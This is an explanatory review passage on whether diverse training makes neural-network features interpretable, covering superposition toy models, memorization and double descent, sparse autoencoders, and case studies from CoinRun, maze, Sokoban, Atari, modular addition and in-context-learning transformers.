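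A calculation shows how the pentagon works. Label the features A to E in order around it, give each direction a squared length of 1.447 and set every bias to −0.447. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and these numbers make the interference between neighbours exactly cancel the bias. If each feature that is present has the value 1, the outputs are:

| Features present | A | B | C | D | E |
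|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model recovers each feature perfectly when it occurs alone. But when A and C occur together, the model misses both and outputs B, which isn't there. If each feature occurs independently in one input in 1,000, A and C occur together in only one input in a million, so this error has little effect on the model's overall performance.

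The two units would be confusing to examine separately. The horizontal unit, for example, is positive for A, B and E and negative for C and D. The five directions are easy to interpret, but one has to know which directions to examine.

### What the model stores when examples are scarce

Elhage and colleagues trained on an unlimited supply of new examples, so their model could not overfit. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of model on fixed sets of examples, partly because earlier work had hinted at a link between overfitting and learning interpretable features. Hilton's team had proposed such a link, and Hilton commented on drafts of the 2023 paper.

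They used 10,000 features and two dimensions. Each feature was absent with probability 0.999 and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. They scaled every example to length 1 and trained for 50,000 updates, each on the whole training set.

An average example contains ten features, and two examples have only about a 1% chance of sharing a feature, since $10{,}000 \times 0.001^2 = 0.01$. Different examples are therefore almost always at right angles to each other.

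With a small training set, the columns of $W$ formed a messy scatter, but the values of $h$ for the training examples formed a regular polygon, with one example at each corner. The model had treated whole examples as features. Henighan and colleagues call these "data point features", as opposed to "generalizing features", which also help on new examples.

The calculation for the pentagon also works for five examples, and there is no risk of two occurring together because the model receives one example at a time. In principle, the model can memorize any number of examples this way if they are all at right angles. The difficulty is that the corners get closer together. To separate $T$ examples exactly, the squared length of each vector has to be

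$$\frac{1}{1 - \cos(360^\circ / T)}$$

which is 1.4 for five examples, 46 for 30 and 507 for 100. Larger sets therefore require larger weights and more numerical precision. In the experiment, the vectors were longest at around 30 examples.

To compare models, Henighan and colleagues measured the dimensionality of each example, which is roughly the share of a dimension that it has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert h_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat h_i \cdot h_j)^2}$$

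Here $\hat h_i$ is $h_i$ scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all training examples, including $i$. For five examples whose unit vectors form a pentagon, the numerator is 1. In the denominator, the example itself contributes 1, its two neighbours contribute $0.309^2 \approx 0.095$ each, and the other two contribute $0.809^2 \approx 0.655$ each. The total is 2.5, so the dimensionality is $1/2.5 = 0.4$, which is two dimensions divided by five examples, or $m/T$ in general.

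The dimensionality of the examples followed $m/T$ closely for small training sets. For large ones, five of the 10,000 features had high dimensionality and formed a pentagon, and the model largely ignored the rest. With only two dimensions, even a model that generalizes can reconstruct only a small part of a new example.

Between these extremes, neither the examples nor the features formed a clear pattern, and the error on new examples rose before it fell as the training set grew. This is a form of double descent in which the size of the training set varies instead of the size of the network. This rise in error was larger with longer training and disappeared when the researchers greatly increased weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero.

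Varying the number of dimensions also showed ranges where a larger model did worse. This gives little support to the suggestion by Hilton's team that large networks might develop interpretable features without diversity, and work on image generators points against it. *Memorization to Generalization* (2025) found that diffusion models, a common type of image generator, stop reproducing their training pictures once the training set is large enough. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports that larger models need more pictures before they stop, because they can memorize more. In Procgen, however, wider networks generalized better from 500 levels, so the effect of size seems to depend on the task.

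### How often does a feature have to occur?

Two researchers repeated the experiment, and their results appeared as comments alongside the original paper. Marius Hobbhahn used fewer, less sparse features and found very similar patterns. He also found double descent with other loss functions and with a ReLU between the layers.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, tried to copy the original set-up exactly. He found the same three regimes, but at different sizes:

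| | Original experiment | Jermyn's repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Polygon of examples starts to break down | about 700 examples | about 100 |
| General features appear | 5,000 examples | 20,000 |
| Highest error on new examples | about 1.01 | up to 5,000 |

At their worst points, both models had errors above 1, which is the error of a model that always outputs zeros. Neither Jermyn nor the original team could explain the differences. The transition looks well supported, but its exact location seems uncertain.

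Jermyn then asked what determines when general features appear. One possibility was that the model switches to them when weight decay penalizes further memorization too heavily. Stronger weight decay should then make it switch sooner, but it made no visible difference. The other possibility was that each feature has to occur several times, in different combinations, before the model can distinguish it from the features around it. The results fitted this explanation much better. If each feature is present with probability $p$, it occurs about $Tp$ times in $T$ examples, and general features appeared when $Tp$ reached roughly 10, even though $p$ varied widely. The pattern was less clean in models with more dimensions.

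The CoinRun study left open whether memorized features disappear when general ones arise. Jermyn's last experiment bears on this question. He trained a model on 30,000 examples, enough for it to learn general features, but included one example five times. The model learned four general features and used the fifth corner of the pentagon for the repeated example. When more than five examples were repeated, the model memorized five of them and had no room left for general features.

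A rough calculation explains this. If there are $n$ features, an example contains about $np$ of them, so memorizing one that occurs $R$ times improves about $Rnp$ individual values. Learning a general feature improves the $Tp$ values where that feature occurs. Memorizing is the better use of a corner when

$$Rnp > Tp, \quad \text{that is,} \quad R > T/n$$

With 30,000 examples and 10,000 features, the threshold is three repeats. In Jermyn's results, the threshold was about $0.4\,T/n$ for larger training sets, while smaller sets needed more repeats than the formula predicts.

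A network can generalize well overall and still memorize a few special cases. Chris Olah, a co-author of the original paper, looked for such cases in a small network with 512 hidden units trained on handwritten digits. Most training images had similar dimensionality by a modified measure, but a few had almost 100 times as much. These were mostly strange-looking digits, which the network may have memorized individually. Hobbhahn got nearly the same results, but Olah called the evidence "far from conclusive".

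### Are memorized examples real features?

In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter questioned whether the model that stores examples generalizes less. With 100 training examples and 10,000 features, one can describe the data as mixtures of the 10,000 features or as 100 patterns that each occur once. The second description fits just as well and is much shorter. The researchers generated the data from the 10,000 features, but the network gets no information about that. If the examples share few features, learning a feature from one example barely helps with the others anyway.

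One of the researchers replied that only the model with general features did better than chance on new examples, but conceded that, given only a small dataset, storing the examples is a reasonable way for a network to represent it. Which representation generalizes depends on how new data is produced, and that can't be determined from the training set alone.

In the commenter's view, a network trained on narrow data may have found a sensible description of that data, but people find it hard to read because they look for buzzsaws and coins, which they know from having seen many levels. This makes the "only if" direction of the diversity hypothesis look less like a claim that narrow training produces messy networks.

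The researcher also argued that large datasets don't remove the problem. Language contains huge numbers of very rare features, such as particular people, restaurants or street intersections. A language model may be trained on plenty of text and still be in the small-data regime for each of these.

### What this predicts for the 100-level agent

If the toy model is a good guide, the agent trained on 100 levels has orderly features specific to individual levels. An arrangement of scenery unique to one level is absent from 99% of games, and two levels never appear on the screen together. Such landmarks are therefore well suited to superposition, and the agent could store many of them in the 32 channels of layer 2b.

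Superposition would explain the low interpretability ratings without assuming that the agent's features are incoherent. If hundreds of landmarks shared the 32 channels, each of the eight rated directions would respond to several unrelated landmarks, and raters would give it a low score for inconsistency.

One could test this by sorting the activations by level instead of by object. For each of the 100 levels, one would search for the direction that maximizes that level's share of the squared activation. If activity were spread evenly across levels, each level's share would be about 1%. A memorizing agent should have directions where one level's share is far higher, and an agent trained on 100,000 levels should have fewer such directions when tested on the same screens.

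Memorization is not always this tidy outside the simplest models, though. Boris the Brave's *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) describes a network trained only on a random table of bits. The network learned the whole table but spread the solution across all its neurons, and it was hard to decipher even though it had only memorized data to store. It seemed able to store about 2 bits per parameter, while Boris the Brave's best hand-built scheme stored 1.58, so part of how the network stores the data remains unexplained.

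Jermyn's rule also fails badly when applied directly to CoinRun. Every level has a coin, so a coin feature would reach the rule's ten occurrences after ten levels. Yet in *Understanding RL Vision*, even agents trained on 1,000 levels had low interpretability ratings.

Part of the explanation may be that the toy model's features occur independently. Ten occurrences of one feature come with ten different sets of other features, which makes that feature easy to isolate. In CoinRun, coins occur together with walls, and successive screens from the same level are nearly identical, so the number of occurrences is a poor measure of how much the agent can learn from them.

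The two networks are also trained on different tasks. The toy model has to reconstruct its entire input, so a general feature helps wherever it occurs. The CoinRun agent only has to predict the reward and choose actions. On 100 familiar levels, landmarks predict the reward better than a buzzsaw detector does, no matter how many buzzsaws the agent has seen.

The toy model also has only two dimensions, so it can represent either examples or features, but not both. The CoinRun network is much larger and may represent both, as in Jermyn's experiment with repeats. An agent trained on 100 levels could then have a decent buzzsaw feature that contributes little to the value function and doesn't appear in the list of eight.

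### Can more variety make channels harder to read?

In the toy model, sparser features lead to more superposition. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which repeated the original experiments with 20 dimensions and up to 160 features, also found that superposition takes over at lower sparsity when there are more features. Both results complicate the diversity hypothesis, because a more varied world usually contains more kinds of things, each rarer.

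If a version of CoinRun had 1,000 kinds of objects and all of them mattered, a layer with 32 channels would have to represent them with overlapping directions, and each channel would respond to dozens of kinds. Someone who looked at channels would conclude that diversity had made the agent less interpretable, though they might conclude the opposite if they found the right directions.

More levels do not have this effect in the actual game, because every level uses the same few sprites. Adding levels leaves buzzsaws as common as before and makes each landmark rarer and less useful. The agent can replace a long list of landmarks with a short list of objects, which might fit into 32 channels with little overlap. That would be consistent with the directions in the main agent, which were each nearly aligned with a single channel. If this is right, interpretability measured channel by channel should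 rise with the number of levels but fall with the number of object types.

A channel can respond to several things without the network using superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating features that don't overlap at all produces the same appearance. They also describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights put several features on one neuron even though there was room for each to have its own. Short training can look like superposition too. In its first run, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* classified 82% of the sparsest features as sharing dimensions in a model with exactly as many dimensions as features. This happened because the model had not trained for long enough.

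Superposition depends on how features are correlated as well as how rare they are. The original toy models mostly used independent features, for which interference is only a nuisance. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained similar models on about 1.6 million passages of real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage.

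Interference could help when words often occur together. "December" and "Christmas" do, so the model can give them similar directions and use each as evidence for the other. The months formed a circle, with seasonal words next to the matching months. Related words also formed clusters in a model with 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay brought them back.

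The coin and the wall in CoinRun show why weight decay has this effect. As before, $c$ and $w$ are 1 when the coin and the wall are on the screen. A model could give them separate directions of length 1, which takes two dimensions and a total squared weight of 2. Or it could give both the same direction, with squared length ½ each, and reconstruct them as

$$c' = w' = \tfrac{1}{2}c + \tfrac{1}{2}w$$

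A single direction shared by the coin and the wall reconstructs both exactly whenever they appear together. It takes only one dimension and a total squared weight of 1, so weight decay favours it. But the model reconstructs a coin without a wall as half a coin and half a wall. It has no separate coin direction, so searching for one will fail.

### Can sparse autoencoders recover the features?

The usual tool for finding overlapping directions is the sparse autoencoder. It takes a layer's activations $x$ and computes a much longer list $z$, most of which should be zero. It then rebuilds the activations from that list:

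$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\, z$$

Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the entries of $z$:

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a candidate feature direction. On the pentagon model's activations, a successful autoencoder would have five active columns, one for each corner. NMF with only two directions cannot give each corner its own direction, and PCA cannot find more than two directions in a two-dimensional space.

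Researchers rarely know the true features of a real network, so they test autoencoders on artificial data. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counts recovery as complete if the autoencoder finds the true features in any order, even if it also has some unused extra ones. Autoencoders have had mixed results by that standard.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, put 3,200 random feature directions into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They told each autoencoder how many features there were and how many should be active, and tested four types:

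| | TopK | The other three types |
|---|---|---|
| All features equally common: true features recovered | 99.9% | almost none |
| Some features much rarer than others: true features recovered | 43% | 7–9% |

TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest entries in $z$ for each input and sets the rest to zero. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because of this strict rule. In the uneven case, which is more realistic, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but the features they did find were almost all among the most common. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

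*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test with over 16,000 artificial features that are correlated and vary in frequency, points to a similar problem. One type of autoencoder improved its reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the true ones. According to *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an autoencoder also learns incorrect directions when it is set to allow the wrong number of active features. In a small test with 50 features in 40 dimensions, the learned directions overlapped least when this number was about right, which suggests a way to choose it.

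Two networks can have the same features but mix them differently across their units, which makes the networks look less alike than they are. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) used TopK autoencoders to recover the features, which revealed the similarity. Comparing the two CoinRun agents trained on each number of levels in this way could show whether agents that memorize the same levels end up with the same landmarks.

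*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to measure how much superposition a network contains. Shi and colleagues describe an effective number of features computed from the share $q_i$ of total activity that belongs to each feature in $z$:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\right)$$

The effective number of features is 4 when four features are equally active, and about 1.2 when one has 97% of the activity and the other three have 1% each. If the agent trained on 100 levels stores landmarks in superposition, its effective number should be higher than that of an agent trained on 100,000 levels, which only needs to represent a short list of objects.

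The autoencoder's bias towards common features could distort such a comparison. Buzzsaws and coins occur in many levels, so an autoencoder is likely to find them. A landmark in one level out of 100 is much rarer, and the autoencoder may miss it even if the agent relies on it. The autoencoder could therefore make the 100-level agent's features look fewer or worse than they are.

Interpretability scores do not solve this problem. Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma 2, but forced the directions to stay close to their random starting values. These features scored 0.87 on an automatic interpretability test, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. They also worked almost as well for detecting concepts and editing the model's answers. Anyone who uses sparse autoencoders to compare CoinRun agents would therefore need to run the same random baseline for each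 agent and check how far the agent's score exceeds it before concluding from a high score that the agent's features are interpretable.

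## Can a network trained on narrow data have interpretable features?

At least one network trained on narrow data has an interpretable feature. A small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, memorized a fixed set of random processes and failed on new ones, but researchers could still state what one of its internal variables meant and predict what would happen when they changed it. This is an exception to the diversity hypothesis's claim that features are interpretable only if training is varied. Most other candidate exceptions are weaker because their training varied in the respect that mattered.

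A convincing counterexample needs an interpretable feature, and training that was narrow at that feature's own level of abstraction. The candidates differ a lot in what varied:

| Network | What varied in training | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Maze agent | 100,000 layouts, and the cheese's place within a corner region | The corner region |
| Sokoban agent | 900,000 layouts | Board size, number of boxes, colours, rules |
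| *Ms. Pac-Man* agent | The agent's moves, and so where everything was | The maze |
| Modular addition network | Pairs of numbers | The rule for adding them |
| Transformer trained on random processes | Unlimited sequences | The processes that produced them |

### Cheese channels in a maze agent

Langosco and colleagues' maze agents often ran to the corner where the cheese had been in training, even when it was elsewhere. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the agent trained with cheese in the top right 5×5 squares and found that it still had a feature for cheese. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels were active wherever the cheese was, including places where it had never been in training.

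They picked out these channels by eye, then tested them by swapping in activations from a different maze. The agent's most probable move at a fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels mainly carry the cheese's location. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have other ways of finding it.

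The cheese feature doesn't refute the diversity hypothesis. The cheese appeared in up to 25 squares and in 100,000 different mazes, so it was useful for the agent to learn what cheese looks like. The network is also convolutional, so a detector learned in one corner works everywhere in the maze. Some of the feature's generality therefore came from the architecture and can't be measured from the training levels.

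Langosco and colleagues trained 15 of these agents, with corner regions from 1×1 to 15×15. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the 5×5 agent, but the 1×1 agent would be a better test. During its training, the cheese was always in the corner itself, which the agent could find from the walls alone. Cheese channels in that agent would be much harder to reconcile with the "only if" part of the hypothesis.

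Failing to find such channels would not show that a network lacks them, though. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also examined a maze agent from Langosco and colleagues' work. The first layer responded to walls, paths and corners, and a later one seemed to pick out the mouse that represents the agent. None of the maps they viewed responded only to the cheese. They suggested that the agent might not need it, or that the cheese might become recognizable only in deeper layers.

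### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent trained on 900,000 levels. The layouts varied, but every level had four boxes on a 10×10 board, and each kind of object was always the same colour.

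Hilton's team suspected that the higher layers of their CoinRun agent were hard to interpret because the game follows a few simple rules. Sokoban's rules are at least as simple, yet Taufeeque and colleagues could label 75 of the 96 channels in a Sokoban agent, and most of those represent planned moves. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box on that square to the right at some point.

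The checks were thorough:

- Erasing the memory of the 59 channels that hold plans cut the share of levels solved by 58%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 11%. A random 37 of the plan channels still gave a 41% cut, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.
- Editing the box channels to produce a different move worked 86% of the time. For channels that track the agent's own path it worked 53% of the time, partly because those channels only matter when the agent isn't pushing a box.
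- Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, had the same kinds of channels.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* had earlier used linear probes to read the same agent's plans. These probes are simple formulas fitted to predict future moves from the activations. Edits based on probes for the agent's path worked only 21% of the time. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

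These features probably fit the hypothesis, because the right plan is different in every level. The rule that a pushed box moves one square is harder for the hypothesis to explain, because it never varied in training, yet one can read it directly from the weights. If "box right" is active on one square, a small grid of weights activates it on the next square to the right, then the next, until the plan reaches a target or an obstacle. Other weights build the plan backwards from the target. At a wall the activation turns negative, and the negative values spread back along the path and erase the plan, so an alternative can form.

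Using this account, the researchers multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend plans. This let the agent solve a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards.

The hypothesis is about features, and this finding is about weights. But it still undermines the explanation for CoinRun's unreadable higher layers, since fixed rules evidently don't have to have that effect. Architecture may be the more important difference. Every channel of the Sokoban network keeps one activation per square of the board, so each activation refers to a known square, while the CoinRun network increasingly merges positions in its higher layers. There is no matching Sokoban agent trained on 100 levels, so it is unclear how much the legibility depends on training on 900,000.

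### Atari games, where the level never changes

In *Ms. Pac-Man*, every game starts in the same maze, and the enemies' movements depend only on what the player does. An agent could in principle memorize one good sequence of moves. DuPlessie's *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models* discouraged this by adding randomness during training. The game repeated the agent's previous action 25% of the time and replaced some other actions with random ones. Without any randomness, the trained agent scored 2,130 points every time.

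DuPlessie then trained a sparse autoencoder on the agent's last hidden layer and examined some of the features by hand. One was active on about 1% of screens, when the player was moving left along the bottom of the maze. It made the agent more likely to continue left or turn up, and less likely to turn back.

This feature has a clear meaning and a sensible effect, but it is specific to one corridor. Hilton's team argued that people can only make sense of features that are general enough, and this one is hardly more general than a landmark in a memorized CoinRun level. But the bottom corridor matters for playing *Ms. Pac-Man*, whereas a hill in the background of CoinRun doesn't matter for survival. This suggests that relevance may matter more than generality in making a feature interpretable.

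The corridor feature does not show that the agent as a whole is interpretable. About 80% of the autoencoder's 2,048 features never became active in 1,000 games, which leaves about 410. The autoencoder keeps 50 features active on each screen, so the average remaining feature is active on about $50/410 \approx 12\%$ of screens. DuPlessie considers features active on more than 10% unlikely to be interpretable. The corridor feature is therefore far from typical, and much of the activity must come from features that are harder to interpret.

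*Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models* (DuPlessie, 2025), a follow-up with 24 agents, reported fewer interpretable features than one would expect from language models. The hypothesis predicts this, but language models differ from this agent in almost every way besides the variety of their training. The best agents consistently had 400 to 550 live features. *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026) suggests that this may be the true number needed for the task. That range is also close to the layer's 512 units, so the limit could come from the network instead.

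*Breakout* and *Pong* each have essentially one level, but the ball and paddles appear in a huge number of combinations. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examined two networks that learned to simulate these games. Linear formulas could read the objects' positions from the networks' activations almost as well as more flexible formulas could. Shifting the activations along the directions in the linear formulas changed the networks' predictions accordingly. This result fits the hypothesis, because the training data contained diverse arrangements of objects. However, the networks were trained to predict what happens next in the game, which encourages tracking every object more than training an agent to play does.

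Fixed scenery also makes it hard to tell what an agent has learned to recognize. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, point out that when an Atari agent groups similar situations together, one can't tell whether it recognizes what they have in common or just responds to similar pixels. They therefore used Procgen games, where the same situation can look quite different from one level to the next. "Moving left along the bottom" is ambiguous in the same way, because in a single maze that situation always looks much the same.

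Procgen could also provide the missing comparison. It includes Chaser, a game modelled on *Ms. Pac-Man* with randomly generated mazes. One could train two identical agents, one on a single maze and the other on 10,000, then use autoencoders with the same settings to compare their features. The method in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* might help, because its autoencoder is also trained to predict the agent's preferences among actions, which should favour features that matter for play.

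### Adding numbers on a clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 7 + 8 = 3 on a 12-hour dial. Networks that learn this task are known for *grokking*: they first memorize the training examples and fail on all others, then, after much more training, suddenly get the others right. Taufeeque and colleagues list modular addition among the toy tasks for which researchers have explained a network's mechanism "very thoroughly".

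The best-known explanation is by Nanda, Chan and colleagues, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Their network added numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113. It turned each number into an angle, $\theta_a = 2\pi k a/113$ for some whole number $k$, and combined the angles with the standard identity

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

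and the matching one for the sine. It then gave each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

One value of $k$ is not enough in practice, because the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong ones score $\cos(2\pi/113) \approx 0.998$. Which wrong answers come close depends on $k$, so adding up the scores for several values makes the right answer stand out. The network used a handful of values. Removing those left it unable to add, while removing all the others did no harm.

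The training set contained only about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, but these were chosen at random, so each number appeared first in about 34 pairs, with different partners. Those combinations are quite diverse, so the readable algorithm doesn't contradict the hypothesis.

The network switched from memorizing to the general method only with weight decay, so the same training pairs produced either memorization or a readable algorithm, depending on the regularization. This supports the idea that generalization leads to interpretability, but it also shows that the diversity of the data alone doesn't determine the outcome.

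The trigonometric mechanism formed gradually while the network was still failing on new pairs, and the failures ended only once the memorized solution faded. A network that generalizes badly can therefore already contain an interpretable mechanism, which makes it more plausible that the 100-level CoinRun agent has a buzzsaw feature too.

### Transformers that memorize their tasks

Language models can often work out a task from a few examples in their input, without changing their weights. This is called in-context learning, and researchers study it by training small transformers on families of artificial tasks. The number of training tasks measures diversity, much like the number of levels in CoinRun.

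Raventós and colleagues used linear regression. Each task has a hidden list of numbers $w$, and the network sees examples of inputs $x$ with outputs $y = w \cdot x$ plus noise. If training uses only $K$ tasks, $w_1$ to $w_K$, the best strategy on those tasks is to work out which one is in play. A perfect reasoner that knew only these tasks would estimate

$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\right)$$

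where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $p_i$ is the probability of task $i$ given the examples. Networks trained on few tasks behave like this reasoner.

Suppose training contained only two tasks, with slopes 1 and 3, and $\sigma = 1$. The network then gets ten examples at $x = 1$ from a new task with slope 2.5, with the noise left out for simplicity. The squared errors add up to 22.5 for slope 1 and 2.5 for slope 3, so slope 3 is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable. The reasoner answers 3, and more examples make it more certain. A general method would fit a line to the examples and answer about 2.5.

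With enough tasks, networks switch to the general method. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports this switch in several settings, including regression and guessing what an urn contains. According to *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), Lu and colleagues showed that the switch comes at a sharp threshold in a simplified model, and the threshold remains when the training tasks are more structured. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds that error on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks, and falls steadily when there are many. Tasks with more dimensions require more variety. The number of tasks isn't the only kind of diversity that matters. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), Goddard, Smith and colleagues used a different measure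 of diversity and again saw specialized solutions give way to general ones as it increased.

Those results describe behaviour, but Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined the internals of networks on both sides of the threshold in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. The networks had to predict the next state in sequences from Markov chains, which are random processes where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities.

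With few chains, the network memorized the tables and identified which chain it was looking at. Gibson and colleagues traced how it did this:

1. It gave each pair of successive states a code, $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$.
2. It averaged the codes over the sequence to get what they call a task vector, $\varphi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$.
3. It used the task vector together with the current state to retrieve the right probabilities.

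Coding pairs is essential. The sequences ABABABAB and AABBAABB contain A and B equally often, so only the pairs show that they probably come from different chains.

To test this account, the researchers took the task vector from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it into the network while the network was reading a sequence from another chain. The network then predicted using the first chain's probabilities. In a network trained on 64 chains, the task vectors also formed a separate cluster for each chain.

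The task vector meets the usual definition of an interpretable feature, since it has a meaning one can state and an effect that makes sense. The hypothesis doesn't hold here even when diversity is judged at the right level of abstraction. The sequences were endlessly varied, but the task vector represents chains, and there were only a few dozen chains. The network also failed on new chains, so the feature didn't depend on generalization.

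This experiment is limited evidence against the hypothesis, which is only about what tends to happen, because the network is tiny and the task is artificial. But it also raises doubts about treating "diverse enough" as a property of the data. The network began to generalize at about 94 chains. That number roughly doubled when the researchers made the general mechanism slower to learn, and rose tenfold when they made memorizing easier by labeling each chain in the network's input. They conclude that the threshold depends on which mechanism gets ahead first.

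At the threshold of 94 chains, some networks learned the general method and others never did, although they differed only in their random starting weights. This makes it possible to vary generalization while holding diversity constant, which the CoinRun study couldn't do. Gibson and colleagues could describe the mechanisms of both kinds of network, so in this task a network didn't have to generalize to be interpretable.

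Training time matters too. Networks trained on between 94 and an estimated 7,000 chains first learned the general method but later started to memorize. The delay before memorization grew roughly as $1/(7{,}000 - K)^2$, where $K$ is the number of chains, so a network trained on 4,000 chains should take about four times as long to start memorizing as one trained on 1,000. If something similar happened in CoinRun, an agent's features could change from general to specific even if its training levels stayed the same.

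### A readable algorithm with unreadable parts

A network's individual features can be hard to interpret even when we can describe what the network does. The modular addition network's algorithm takes a few lines to write down, but its parts make sense only to someone who already knows the algorithm. For example, a unit that follows $\cos\theta_a$ with $k = 14$ is most active for 0 and nearly as active for 8, 16 and 24. A CoinRun-style rater who saw only the strongest examples might notice a pattern, but would have trouble naming it or seeing how it relates to addition.

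The memorizing transformer is similar. Which chain produced a sequence is a clear question, but there is no reason for any one coordinate of the task vector, or the code for a particular pair of states, to mean anything. Gibson and colleagues also had the list of chains and knew which one had produced each sequence. Someone without that list would have seen the clusters but not known what they represented.

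Similarly, Hilton's raters examined eight directions in each CoinRun agent, one at a time, looking for objects they knew from the game. If the 100-level agent works by identifying which level it is in and how far along it is, that algorithm is easy to describe, but the raters' method was badly suited to finding it. Diverse training may therefore be necessary for features that people can name from examples, but not for networks that people can understand by other means.

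The swapping experiment could be adapted to CoinRun to find out. Researchers would first have to find the few directions in the first dense layer that best distinguish the training levels and the time left in them, then swap only the activations along those directions between two screens. Swapping a whole layer would be uninformative, because everything after it depends on that layer alone, so the network would produce the other screen's output. The swap was informative in the transformer because information about the current state took a separate route.

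Suppose one screen is 200 timesteps from the coin and the other is 20. With a reward of 1, their values should be about $0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$ and $0.999^{20} \approx 0.98$. If the agent relies on memorized levels, the swap should move the first value most of the way to the second, and swapping equally many random directions should move it much less.

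## Do networks trained on broad data always have interpretable features?

No, networks trained on hundreds of millions of pictures, or on huge amounts of text, still contain many features that people cannot interpret. This does not refute the "if" part of the diversity hypothesis, because Hilton's team claimed only that diverse training very often produces interpretable features. A network's design and training method also affect how interpretable its features are, even when the training data stay the same.

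### The same game in a deeper network

In the CoinRun study, Hilton's team thought that cutting IMPALA's 12 convolutional layers to five had helped interpretability the most, because it gathered the object features in one layer. The game was equally varied for both networks, so diversity cannot explain the difference. However, the team gave no ratings for the deeper network, so the comparison rests on their impression.

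The deeper network may have had the same features, but in a form that was harder to find. That possibility also weakens the evidence for "only if", because the raters who found few interpretable features in the 100-level agents examined only eight directions in each and could have missed others.

A language model's design also affects how interpretable its neurons are. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests a network that keeps only the largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. For each of 100 random neurons, the language model GPT-4o-mini read the passages that activated the neuron most and wrote a description. It then used only that description to judge which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse network and 66.7% for an ordinary network of the same width, compared with 50% for guessing.

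### Single units in image networks

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured how well single units in image networks match human concepts by comparing each unit's responses with a large set of labelled concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. They also tested whether random mixtures of units match concepts equally well, as they should if single units have no special role.

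*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study, concludes that the units are significantly more interpretable than an arbitrary set of axes. This fits CoinRun, where the useful directions nearly matched single channels. The longer study also links interpretability to how well a network's features generalize, which supports one step in the reasoning behind the diversity hypothesis. But like any score based on a fixed list of concepts, this one misses units that respond to anything not on the list.

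*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* tested how more training data affects interpretability. The study covered 767 units from nine networks. More than 1,900 crowd workers saw examples for a unit, then chose which of two photographs activated it more strongly. For two network designs, the study compared a version trained on about 1 million photographs with one trained on 400 million pictures from a different collection.

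The larger collection made no practical difference. People shown real photographs as examples were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, although their accuracy at classifying photographs ranged from about 60% to 85%.

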